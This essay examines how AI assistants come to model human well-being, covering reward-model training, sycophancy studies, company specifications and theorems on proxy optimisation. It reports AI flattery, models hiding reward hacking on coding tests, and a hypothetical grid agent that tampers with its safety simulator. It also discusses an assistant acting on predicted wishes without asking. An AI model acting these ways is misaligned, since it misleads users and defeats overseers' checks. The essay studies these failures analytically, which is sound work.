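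Yudkowsky does not think the AI should try to win Ana over. He suspects that it would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. He thinks friends should not go beyond what the other person would readily agree to, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He does not hold a superintelligence to the same rule. But he also writes that CEV would have no moral authority, and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. Ana could say the same about her better-informed self. If her assistant only gives advice, she can ignore it, but if it acts on what she would want with more knowledge, it may already have sent her letter of resignation.

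## The account of the good in today's AI models

The AI assistants that people now ask for advice are language models, which learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Most of their implicit account of what is good for people comes from that text, from the ratings people give their answers, and from documents in which companies describe how they want the models to behave.

### Learning from ratings

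A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further. Sharma, McCain and colleagues explain in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that human feedback still plays a central part in this, although companies now also use artificial examples. A common method has four steps:

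1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same question.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one.
3. From many such choices, the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r.
4. The developers adjust the first model so that it writes answers with higher scores.

The third step uses the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The developers choose the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with two options and β set at 1, so the reward model treats a consistent weakness for praise as evidence that praise is better.

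Suppose Ana asks whether she should leave her job to nurse her father, and she could get one of two answers. The first contains praise for her devotion and advice to trust her heart. The second contains questions about how she would pay the rent in the third year and whether her father wants her to do this. If 73 of 100 raters prefer the first answer, it scores 1 point higher than the second.

The fourth step can make the model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from the way it wrote before. In the standard version, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the model originally gave the praise 20% of the time and λ is 0.5, it will give the praise 65% of the time. If λ is 0.25, it will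 do so 93% of the time, although more than a quarter of the raters preferred the other answer.

The score depends only on the question and the answer, not on what happens to Ana over the next three years, because the raters chose within a minute or two of reading. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a credit-assignment problem. Outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal arrive late and are hard to observe, so training relies on whatever signal is plentiful. If Ana regrets her resignation eighteen months later, it is hard to know which of several hundred conversations to blame.

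Like Norma's choices, the ratings only compare the options with one another. If the developers added 5 points to every answer to one question, the predicted choices would stay the same. The ratings can therefore show that one reply to Ana was better than another, but not that either was better for her than ringing a friend.

Approval is still a good proxy in many cases. Anderson and colleagues accept that it works well when a person can judge success immediately, such as when code runs or an explanation makes sense. Raters may also mark an answer down for being rude, false or dangerous. But on questions about how to live, a model that learned only from ratings would in effect treat whatever people approve of on first reading as good for them. That resembles desire theory, except that the desire being satisfied is about the model's answer, and the rest of the person's life may not go as they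 want.

### Flattery

The best-known result of rewarding approval is sycophancy, which Anderson and colleagues define as unjustified agreement or endorsement. For instance, a model may accept a user's version of events on weak evidence or support a plan that may do harm. An assistant can be kind without being sycophantic. It can tell a user that anyone would be upset after such a quarrel with her brother without telling her that she was in the right.

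In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, even though OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave includes a rule against flattery. According to *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted different feedback signals. The model's behaviour followed those signals rather than the published rule.

Sharma and colleagues looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a model made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They used software that summarises conversations without showing them to anyone to rate whether each conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this disempowerment potential. They mostly measured potential because they could seldom tell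 from a transcript what the user valued or what happened next.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were much higher when people talked about relationships and how to live. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, and the model wrote them, with emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before sending. It also labeled people who weren't in the conversation "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about them. Some users who sent messages drafted by the AI later expressed regret, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

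Users nevertheless gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained specifically to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. Training an assistant on either signal would therefore somewhat encourage it to make people's judgements for them.

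Sharma and colleagues mention a more favourable explanation, that people may want to hand over some decisions. Norma would have been better off if someone else had decided, and she would have been right to be pleased. The thumbs-up data can't show whether users felt this kind of relief or were flattered. The data also come only from users who chose to leave feedback, and that group may have changed over time. This makes it hard to interpret another finding, that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The regrets are stronger evidence, because in those cases the same person approved of the message when she sent it and rejected it later.

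Developers can't solve the problem just by making models less agreeable. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when an assistant affirmed too much and again when it became cold. They blame this partly on a mismatch of roles, since most assistants follow instructions like a concierge, even when the user would rather have a coach. Questions about the rent are an intrusion if Ana wants her letter checked for spelling, but they may be just what she needs if she has been awake for a week wondering what to do.

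### People who took the advice

What assistants tell people matters partly because people seem to act on it. *Tailored to you* (2026), which examines the effects of personalised models over time, cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes. Participants later reported following its advice about matters such as health, careers and relationships. Anderson and colleagues add that the participants' well-being did not improve.

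The result is evidence against any claim that popular advice must be doing people good, but it is weaker evidence that the advice was bad. The conversations lasted only twenty minutes, and few single conversations, even with a doctor or a priest, would measurably affect someone's well-being some weeks later. People also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and they may have counted things they were going to do anyway.

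Advice can also lower people's well-being while helping them do what they value. Suppose an assistant had helped Ana see that she wanted to nurse her father, and she had resigned. Her well-being would probably have fallen, and the trial would have counted the advice as a failure, even though she might have called it the best of her life. A trial that measured only well-being could not distinguish her from someone who had followed bad diet advice.

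People do not accept everything an AI recommends. *Tailored to you* also describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the justification was bad. This is reassuring about models that justify their advice badly, but a fluent model can give a good-sounding justification for almost anything, and training on approval rewards it for doing so.

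To study flattery more directly, Cheng and colleagues compared models' advice with advice from crowds of human volunteers and online contributors. *Tailored to you* reports that the models were more sycophantic. Anderson and colleagues say the models protected users' self-image and endorsed questionable versions of events far more often than people did. The comparison depends on which people are chosen. Strangers on the internet may be harsher than a friend, so a model could be more agreeable than the crowd but no more agreeable than Ana's sister-in-law.

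In experiments with users published in 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic models lowered people's prosocial intentions (their willingness to act for the benefit of others) and made them more dependent on the AI. Suppose Ana quarrels with her brother and describes the quarrel to such a model. It agrees that he was unfair, and she feels better and gives the answer a thumbs-up. But she is now a little less likely to ring him and a little more likely to open the app after the next quarrel. She may still ring him, since the finding concerns intentions rather than actions. Even so, a reward model would not detect either change, and a company that counted visits would see the second as success.

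The lower prosocial intentions are a particular problem for any account of the good that considers only the user. A hedonist might find that flattery made Ana's evening more pleasant. But it didn't do the same for her brother's, and she may well care more about that than about her own evening.

### Two written accounts

Companies know that ratings are a poor guide on their own, and some have written down what they want from their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Azar reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that the company uses the document directly in training, to produce artificial examples and to rank answers.

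Askell and colleagues list five things that Claude should attend to when it helps someone. In Ana's case they might look like this:

| What Claude should consider | What it might be for Ana |
|---|---|
| Immediate desires | A draft of her letter of resignation |
| Final goals | Being free to look after her father |
| Background standards | A letter that keeps her on good terms with her employer |
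| Autonomy | Her right to decide about her own job |
| Well-being | How the next three years, and the years after them, will go for her |

Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, but "without being paternalistic or dishonest". The company describes users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". Claude may raise concerns, but it should normally do a task the way the user wants, even if it disagrees.

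The constitution also has a rule that users may depend on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". A man who asks for some code may not want to learn programming, so Claude should just write it. The situation is different if he has said he wants to get better at programming. If Ana turns to Claude for comfort at three in the morning, it can comfort her while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

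This is a modest form of idealisation, in which Claude has to predict what Ana would think of her habit if she considered it calmly. The answer will usually be at a short distance, in Yudkowsky's sense, since she could confirm or correct it in a sentence. The earlier difficulties return in harder cases, such as when, after a year of nightly conversations, Ana might on reflection endorse her dependence partly because of those conversations.

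Askell and colleagues do not commit themselves to a theory of welfare. They want people to leave a conversation feeling better off, which fits hedonism. The test of reflection is closer to an informed-desire theory. Their view that honesty, genuine connection and support for a person's growth are marks of real care is close to an objective-list theory. When the theories recommend different things, as they do for Ana, the document has no weights for combining them. Anthropic deliberately leaves that to Claude's judgement because it thinks good judgement handles unforeseen cases better than fixed rules do.

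Anthropic also prefers judgement to rules because teaching a model one narrow habit can change its behaviour much more broadly. In Anthropic's example, developers teach Claude always to recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Claude might learn that it is the kind of thing that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule meant to protect people would then have worsened the model's implicit account of what is good for them.

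OpenAI, by contrast, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, March 2026). Under the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, a model follows OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then those of the user. OpenAI argues that if its models decided whether to obey people based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding what is moral for everyone. If a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, for example, the model should write the plan without first making the user justify the venture.

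This avoids some disputes about the good, but not all of them. In the same document, OpenAI promises to train its models to benefit the user, not to increase revenue or time on the site that does the user no good. To keep that promise, somebody has to decide which hours with a chatbot benefit people. If Ana spends every evening for a month talking to ChatGPT about her father, OpenAI needs a view about whether those evenings were good for her, and it can't base that view only on her approval.

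OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions do not cover. Under the new version's five values, models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support people's agency and act with care. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. Ana's father would therefore count even though he is not the user. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to keep caring about people in a conversation even when it is not working for them.

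*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage about idealisation, though the passage doesn't use the word. A model that aims for immediate approval is least useful where people most need it. But a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to facts she has overlooked, or to a chance to think again, and bring these up where appropriate. For example, someone about to send an angry email might be glad of a pause. But the model may not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

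That rule would have stopped the assistant from sending Ana's letter on Friday based on its prediction of what she would decide on Sunday. The rule also partly addresses the problem of learning things in different orders. The model can tell Ana about both the carers' lost pensions and the people who treasured those years, and leave it to her what to make of them, though it still has to choose which to mention first.

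Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the new Spec is much like the old one and has two complaints that bear on Ana. He says that several principles support the same answer in many of the new examples, so the examples don't teach a reader or a model what to do when principles conflict. He also objects that OpenAI removed an instruction to love humanity, apparently as part of retiring its guidance on style, when love for humanity is not a matter of style.

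He also contrasts the two companies' methods. The Spec consists of principles for action, while the constitution describes a character. The difference might be hard to notice in an ordinary conversation. Both models should draft the letter if Ana insists, and both may ask about the rent first. The difference would matter more if Ana gave an assistant control of her calendar and her savings and stopped checking. If its developers had aimed for it to care about her flourishing, it would have a reason to act for her good without instructions, whereas if they had aimed for it to be faithful to her intent, it would have more reason to ask her first. The first kind of assistant would have more opportunity both to help her and to impose a mistaken view of her good.

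Neither document describes exactly what the models do. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI said in October that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. In its March article, OpenAI explained that training lags behind changes to the text and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation. Anyone asking whether people could accept a model's account of their good would therefore need to examine the model's behaviour as well as the text, since a person could approve of the whole constitution and still dislike what Claude told them.

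### Whose values the documents contain

One criticism of such documents is that they present one culture's values as universal. Mor, Abend and colleagues write in an article on the website of Oxford's AI ethics institute that the constitution aims to instil in Claude the values that Anthropic wishes it to follow. Outside reviewers and several Claude models commented on the document, but a single American company made the final decisions.

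Askell and colleagues try to address this worry by drawing on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life. They observe that people often see flattery and manipulation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. The view of flattery and manipulation would probably get wide agreement, but the view of paternalism and moralising is more specific to particular cultures. In many families, an aunt who told Ana firmly what she owed her father would be doing her duty, and nobody would call it disrespect. The user's right to decide about "things within their own life and purview" is also culturally specific. Ana's brother may think the whole family should decide who nurses their father. An assistant that keeps treating the decision as Ana's alone is siding with her against him without saying so.

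The obvious remedy is to ask more people. OpenAI has had participants rank four candidate answers to questions on which reasonable people might disagree, and compared their rankings and reasons with the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also asked the public where they disagree with the balance struck in the October version. This is better than not asking, though how much it helps depends largely on who takes part.

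Asking more people also doesn't solve the problem if a reward model pools their answers. Suppose 70% of raters prefer "it's your decision" and 30% prefer "talk to your brother before you decide". The formula gives the first answer a lead of about 0.85, and a model trained on that score will favour it with everyone, including the 30%. Tailoring answers to each user could work better, but it would mean inferring from a user's name or country how much their family's opinion ought to count, which many people would find more offensive than a standard answer. Agreement on the wording of a value would not be enough either. On the Flourishing AI Benchmark, general and Christian judges both favoured forgiveness but marked the same answer differently.

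### Predicting how satisfied people are

The text that models learn from may shape their account of the good as much as any document does. Researchers can test part of this by asking models what makes people satisfied and checking the answers against what people say. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used World Values Survey data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. They gave four models a description of each person, including age, income, health, job, country and how much freedom the person felt they had, and asked the models to predict how satisfied that person was with life, from 0 to 10. All four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) are now well behind the best, so the exact error rates are out of date.

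For comparison, the researchers fitted an ordinary linear regression, which gives each characteristic a fixed weight and adds them up. Its predictions missed people's actual answers by 1.37 points on average. GPT and Llama missed by 1.57, and Gemma, the worst, by 1.80. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that losing a job or getting married changes a person's satisfaction by about 0.4 of a point. The comparison somewhat favoured the regression, because it was fitted to 80% of the survey, while the models had no special training for the task. Even the regression was wrong by well over a point, so much of a person's satisfaction evidently depends on things that were not in the description.

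The pattern of the errors is more informative than their size. The models did best with people who rated their lives between 6 and 8, and worst with those who answered 4 or less. They were therefore least reliable about the people who most needed help. They also got the importance of several things wrong:

| Characteristic | How the models' predictions compared with the survey |
|---|---|
| Feeling free to choose | All four gave it too little weight |
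| Income | All four made the difference between poor and rich too small |
| Education | Three of the four, all but Claude, gave it too much weight |
| Thinking democracy important | Too much weight |
| Unemployment and poor health | Right direction, but too large a penalty |

An adviser who relied on these predictions would tend to recommend another degree too often and worry too little about a loss of control. The error about freedom is the most awkward for an AI that acts on people's behalf, because the AI might itself reduce the freedom it undervalues. However, the survey's weights are only correlations. People who are satisfied for other reasons may feel freer because they are satisfied, and giving someone more freedom would then help less than the weights imply.

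Satisfaction varied far more between countries than the models predicted. After allowing for income, health and the other characteristics, the actual differences from the United States ranged from 2.1 points below to 1.0 above. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were less satisfied. The models mostly predicted differences of no more than half a point, although each description included the person's country. Their errors were generally larger in countries that were poorer and had less internet access. Satisfaction also rises more steeply with income in poorer countries than in rich ones, but the models predicted almost the same slope in both. An AI that used these predictions to help a charity choose between cash grants and something else would undervalue cash in poorer countries, where it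 is worth most.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models learned mainly from text by and about people in rich countries. They also think the models rely on similarities between words. People publicly discuss education as a mark of success, so a model may infer that educated people are satisfied, even though the survey shows little connection between education and satisfaction after adjusting for income, health and marriage.

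To test the second idea, the researchers gave the models fabricated papers to read. In one version, the papers reported that people who listened to unicorn voices every day were more satisfied with life and people with a dinosaur companion were less satisfied. The models then made predictions about people who heard messages from mythical beings, befriended creatures that spoke in riddles, or kept an ancient dragon as a pet, none of which the papers mentioned. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually from one end of this series to the other, and the shift reversed when the researchers reversed the findings. Claude's predictions hardly changed.

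The experiment shows that models extend a finding to things that sound similar, but this may not be a fault. Someone who knew nothing about dragons but had learned that dinosaurs made people miserable might reasonably be wary of dragons. It would be a mistake to reason this way about education when good data exist, but an experiment with unicorns can't establish that the models do so.

None of this shows which theory of welfare a model's advice favours. Life satisfaction is one measure of welfare, but people's answers partly reflect how their families are doing. A model could correctly predict that Ana would be less satisfied after she resigned and still help her to resign. But any assistant that cares about people's long-term flourishing needs such forecasts. A person who fully endorsed the assistant's aims could still get bad advice because the assistant had learned about lives unlike hers.

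Supplying a missing fact did not fully correct Claude's forecasts of life satisfaction. Claude initially predicted that people in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya would be about as satisfied as Americans, or more so. The researchers then told it that people in Sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied with their lives than people in most other parts of the world. Its predictions for all four countries fell towards the true figures but remained too high. Its predictions for Latin America also changed, though the sentence did not mention that region, and there were early signs that Claude was weighing characteristics such as income and health differently. A developer who corrected a model's predictions for Ethiopia in this way would therefore need to recheck its predictions for other countries, such as Mexico.

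## How small errors in the account grow

An adviser that gives education too much weight might recommend an evening course that someone doesn't need. She can ignore the advice, and if she takes it, she loses a few evenings. The same error is more serious in an AI that runs her calendar and savings and keeps trying to raise its score, because it will keep moving her time and money into education as long as the score rises. Leaving something out of the account altogether can be even worse.

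### What happens to the goods an AI leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study omissions with a mathematical model. It makes four main assumptions:

- A person cares about L things, and she prefers more of each, other things being equal.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one thing means less of another. Each thing also has a lowest possible level.
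- The AI's proxy counts only J of the L things, and nobody changes it.
- The AI keeps raising its score until it can go no higher. The model assumes nothing else about how it works.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, everything the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. Suppose an omitted good were still above its minimum. The AI could give up a little of it without affecting its proxy score, and spend the freed resources on something the proxy does count. This would raise the score, so the world could not yet have settled.

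Suppose Ana divides 100 waking hours a week between looking after herself (a hours) and being with her father (b hours). She values this time as ln a + ln b, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. Her AI counts only the time she spends looking after herself.

| Hours for herself (the AI's score) | Hours with her father | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
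| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

If Ana has been neglecting herself, the AI helps at first, because raising her own time from 10 hours to 50 gives her the best possible week. But the AI's score keeps rising as her own time goes past 50 hours. Going from 99 hours to 99.99 adds only 1% to the score, yet it harms Ana more than going from 50 to 99 did, because it cuts her time with her father from an hour a week to 36 seconds.

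Even with careful designers and a perfectly correct theory of Ana's welfare, an AI will take resources away from her father's comfort wherever his comfort isn't part of her own good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they build the proxy from the first two, which are easier to measure. In the simulation, the true total of all four goods rises for a while, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting point whichever two goods the designers count.

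A second theorem describes when the damage has no limit. It requires that, for any given level of value, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In such a world, maximising any incomplete proxy will push true value below any given level, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough. Ana's case meets the condition, since ln b falls without limit as b approaches zero.

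### How much an omission costs

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophy paper, Neth raises two objections to the second theorem. The first is that a great deal depends on the proviso about how far an omitted good can fall. Suppose Ana starts with one hour a week for herself, and her father's hospital appointments mean that her time with him can't drop below 10 hours. The AI will then stop at 90 hours for herself and 10 with him, which raises the value of her week from 4.6 to 6.8. The second objection is that compactness rules out any scale of value with a floor. There may well be a limit to how bad Ana's week can get, but a bad proxy could still ruin it.

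Neth suggests a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some good omitted from the proxy is above its minimum now, and any possible state with that good at its minimum would be worse than the present one. In that case, an AI that fully maximises the proxy will leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. Neth's example is an academic department that counts publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing significance altogether. This condition is easier to accept than compactness because it needs only a ranking of states, not a measure of how much better one is than another. Many things people care about seem to meet it, including Ana's time with her father. Like the original theorems, it covers only where the process ends, not how quickly it gets there.

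These results are about goods that have no weight in the proxy. Giving a good too little weight can be much less harmful. Suppose the AI maximises ln a + 0.1 ln b, so that it gives Ana's father a tenth of the weight she does. It will settle on about 91 hours for her and 9 for him, for a true value of 6.7, which is a poor week but not a disaster. However, this depends on the AI's objective reflecting that extra hours add less and less. If it maximises a + 0.1b instead, every hour it moves from him to her raises the score by 0.9, so it will leave him with none. A designer who includes diminishing returns but gets the weights badly wrong may therefore do less harm than one who gets the weights nearly right but leaves diminishing returns out.

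### Changing the target and stopping early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three remedies would work in their model, if the designers could carry them out.

1. *Hold everything else still.* The AI may raise the goods in its proxy only if it leaves the omitted ones unchanged. Any rise in the score is then a real gain. If Ana wastes 20 hours a week on paperwork, the AI can give her those hours without touching her time with her father. But it would have to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed.
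2. *Update the proxy often.* At each check, the designers choose the goods that the person currently cares about most for the resources they use. If the AI changes the world slowly enough between checks, and never reduces an omitted good except to raise a counted one, each step is an improvement. Without that assumption about waste, the only safe choice is to switch the AI off at once.
3. *Do both.* The AI trades only between the goods that matter most and least at that moment, and holds the others still. Repeating this leads to the best possible state.

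The speed limit in the second remedy matters because it lets people stop the AI after a small loss. Suppose Ana begins with 10 hours for herself and the AI moves 20 hours between checks. Her weeks will score 6.8, 7.6, 7.8 and then 7.6, and she can stop it there. If it moves 89 hours before the first check, her score will already have fallen from 6.8 to 4.6 when she sees it.

Neth objects that the full remedy requires designers to measure every good and how much it matters, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. A more modest plan is to let the AI run until things get worse, stop it, and try to build a better proxy. People would then need to know only whether life is improving, though that can be hard to judge when the harm is delayed, as it would be if Ana began to regret her resignation after eighteen months. The AI must also let people switch it off.

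Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also argue for limits, using a model in which the AI judges only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They imagine an AI that writes software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. A clumsy AI would do little damage, since nobody would accept its changes. A very capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but it could not list every such trick in advance.

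Marklund and colleagues prove that an AI can do better than nothing even if its proxy contains very little information about what people want, as long as it doesn't pursue the proxy too hard. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Developers already apply limits of this kind when they penalise a language model for moving too far from how it wrote before, or when they stop training early. The theorem is good evidence against the idea that any error in an AI's account must end in disaster, but it establishes only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, not how to find them. A limit also reduces the good an AI can do, so companies that compete on capability have a reason to loosen it.

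### Whether value is fragile

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion years earlier without the mathematics. In *Value is Fragile*, he argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed human values shapes it. He gives three examples of a mind that has nearly all of our values but lacks one:

- Without boredom, it finds the single best experience and replays it for ever.
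- Without the idea that feelings should be about something real, it feels as if it has made discoveries and helped friends, but does neither.
- Without any value placed on experience itself, it makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

"A single blow and all value shatters", Yudkowsky writes, though he adds that not every blow would do this.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* argues that an intelligent being need not get bored, because an AI would need to explore only as much as its goals required and could then repeat the best thing it had found. People value a steady supply of new things for its own sake, though evolution may have given us boredom because exploring was useful.

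*Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work, compares the problem to a telephone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone 90% similar to your friend. The comparison is fair for Yudkowsky's three examples, where a value is missing entirely, but poor for many other errors. A cook who uses slightly too little salt still makes a recognisable soup, and the AI that gave Ana's father a tenth of the proper weight still left him nine hours a week.

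Marklund and colleagues try to calculate how much information designers would have to give an AI to make a fixed target safe. Their lower bound is D/p bits, where D grows with the information needed to pick out a single safe outcome, and p is the best chance that even a capable AI has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A smaller p raises the bound because more of the safe outcomes will turn out to be unreachable, so the AI needs a longer list of alternatives. For a coding agent, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

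The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. A second version of the theorem lets the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but still not between groups. Human values don't seem to work like this. Anyone who learns that Ana hates leaving her father in pain can guess what she would think of thousands of situations nobody has described to them. If an AI can make the same guesses, designers may need to tell it far less.

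### An AI that values its own concept of flourishing

AI safety researchers have discussed making an AI value the concept of human flourishing that it learns from human language, instead of a definition written by its designers. An AI that has learned from enough language must have some concept of human flourishing, or it could not follow what people mean by the phrase. The proposal is meant for a future AGI that models the world and chooses between possible plans by how appealing each one is, as a human brain may do.

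1. The AI learns about the world until it has the concept.
2. The designers look for the activity inside the AI that represents it, perhaps by recording what is active when people in videos talk about human flourishing.
3. They check that this activity represents flourishing itself, and not just somebody saying the words.
4. They edit the AI so that the concept is extremely appealing and nothing else is.
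5. The AI then favours plans that fit the concept well.

Such an AI would have little reason to fool itself into believing that everyone was flourishing. It would judge that plan by its current concept of flourishing, and an AI's false beliefs about people do not make them flourish.

But the fourth step is probably too strict. An AI that valued only flourishing would have to work out from first principles, every time, why it should charge its batteries. In practice it would also need to put some value on the means to flourishing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how even a small value of this kind can outweigh the goal itself. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 100 points, but the AI must then wait 999 steps before it can try again. Pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points a step. If the designers also give the AI 0.2 points for every step it spends one move short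 of the goal, it will score twice as much by staying there forever. In the same way, an AI that put a little value on Ana's savings for their own sake might keep saving for her father's painkiller pump and never buy it.

More fundamentally, the concept may be too imprecise to guide an AI through situations that nobody has seen. It consists of associations with health, friendship, laughter, freedom, growing up and much else, which mostly go together in the lives that people have written about. An advanced AI could create lives that have some of these without the others, such as the lives of people who have removed their own capacity for grief, or of human minds that run on computers. The AI would then have to follow some of the associations and drop others, and its designers would not control which. It might even stop people from changing themselves, on the grounds that the results were no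 longer human.

People's concepts also break down in strange cases. Pessimists reply that a person can think about the case, notice how she feels about it and change her mind. When she asks whether something is flourishing, she draws on all her moral reasoning and emotional responses. The AI has only the associations it picked up from what people said about earlier cases.

Optimists answer that language models already extend human moral judgement to new situations rather well. One guess is that if you thought for a day about how the world might develop, your verdict would be closer to that of Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, than to the verdicts of most other people after a day's thought. This is plausible, given how much people disagree, but it may not hold for longer reflection. People who kept thinking for years might come to agree with one another because they share many emotional responses,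 and the model might not reach the same conclusions.

The evidence on what models know is mixed. The models that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested were generally less accurate about people who were dissatisfied or lived in poorer countries. Newer models may well do better, but an AI that could create new kinds of life would be working much further from its training data than a model assessing any survey respondent in Ethiopia.

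An AI can also know what people value without acting on it. One version of GPT-4o flattered its users despite a published rule against flattery. Neth cites work from 2025 in which language models exploited flaws in the scoring of coding problems and hid that they had done so.

An AI whose values usually match people's may still choose badly if it searches widely. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* considers a case in which researchers have made sure that an AI's values rarely differ much from human values across a sample of situations. If the values differ badly in one situation in a thousand, an assistant that handles situations as they arise will seldom go wrong. But an agent that compares a million plans may misjudge a thousand of them, and because it picks the plan with the highest score, it is especially likely to pick one that it overrates.

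### No easy eutopia

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that even an AI with a sensible account of the good might produce a future much worse than the best one possible. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best that humanity could realistically achieve, and a eutopia if it has at least 90%, with extinction counting as zero. They measure value by gambles, so a future is worth less than half of the best if a 50% chance of the best and a 50% chance of extinction would be better than that future for certain.

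"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and little animal suffering. Such a world could still contain a serious mistake that its inhabitants did not notice. For example, it might be much smaller than it could have been, or it might mistreat conscious computer programs. Its inhabitants might also have the wrong theory of well-being. The main theories give similar advice at present, because money, health and education help people according to all of them. With advanced technology, their advice would diverge. A civilisation of blissful minds that did nothing might lose almost everything of value if hedonism were false, while a civilisation of friendship and achievement might waste most of its resources if hedonism were true.

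MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more. By my calculation, about 1.5% are worth at least half that much.

The result depends mostly on multiplying the five factors. If the value of a future were their average instead, about 69% of futures would be at least half as good as the one-in-a-thousand future. Multiplying makes sense for some goods, since a happy life with no freedom may be worth little, but it is less obvious that a small loss of variety should reduce the value of everything else. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* adds that the factors can't fall below zero, so the model leaves out futures worse than extinction.

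MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider "easygoing" views, on which a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as the best, but they think few plausible views are easygoing. If value keeps rising in proportion to resources, a wonderful civilisation that filled only our galaxy would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. If value has an upper limit, but good and bad things count separately towards it, using even one part in 10²² of all resources for bad ends could keep a future from being mostly great.

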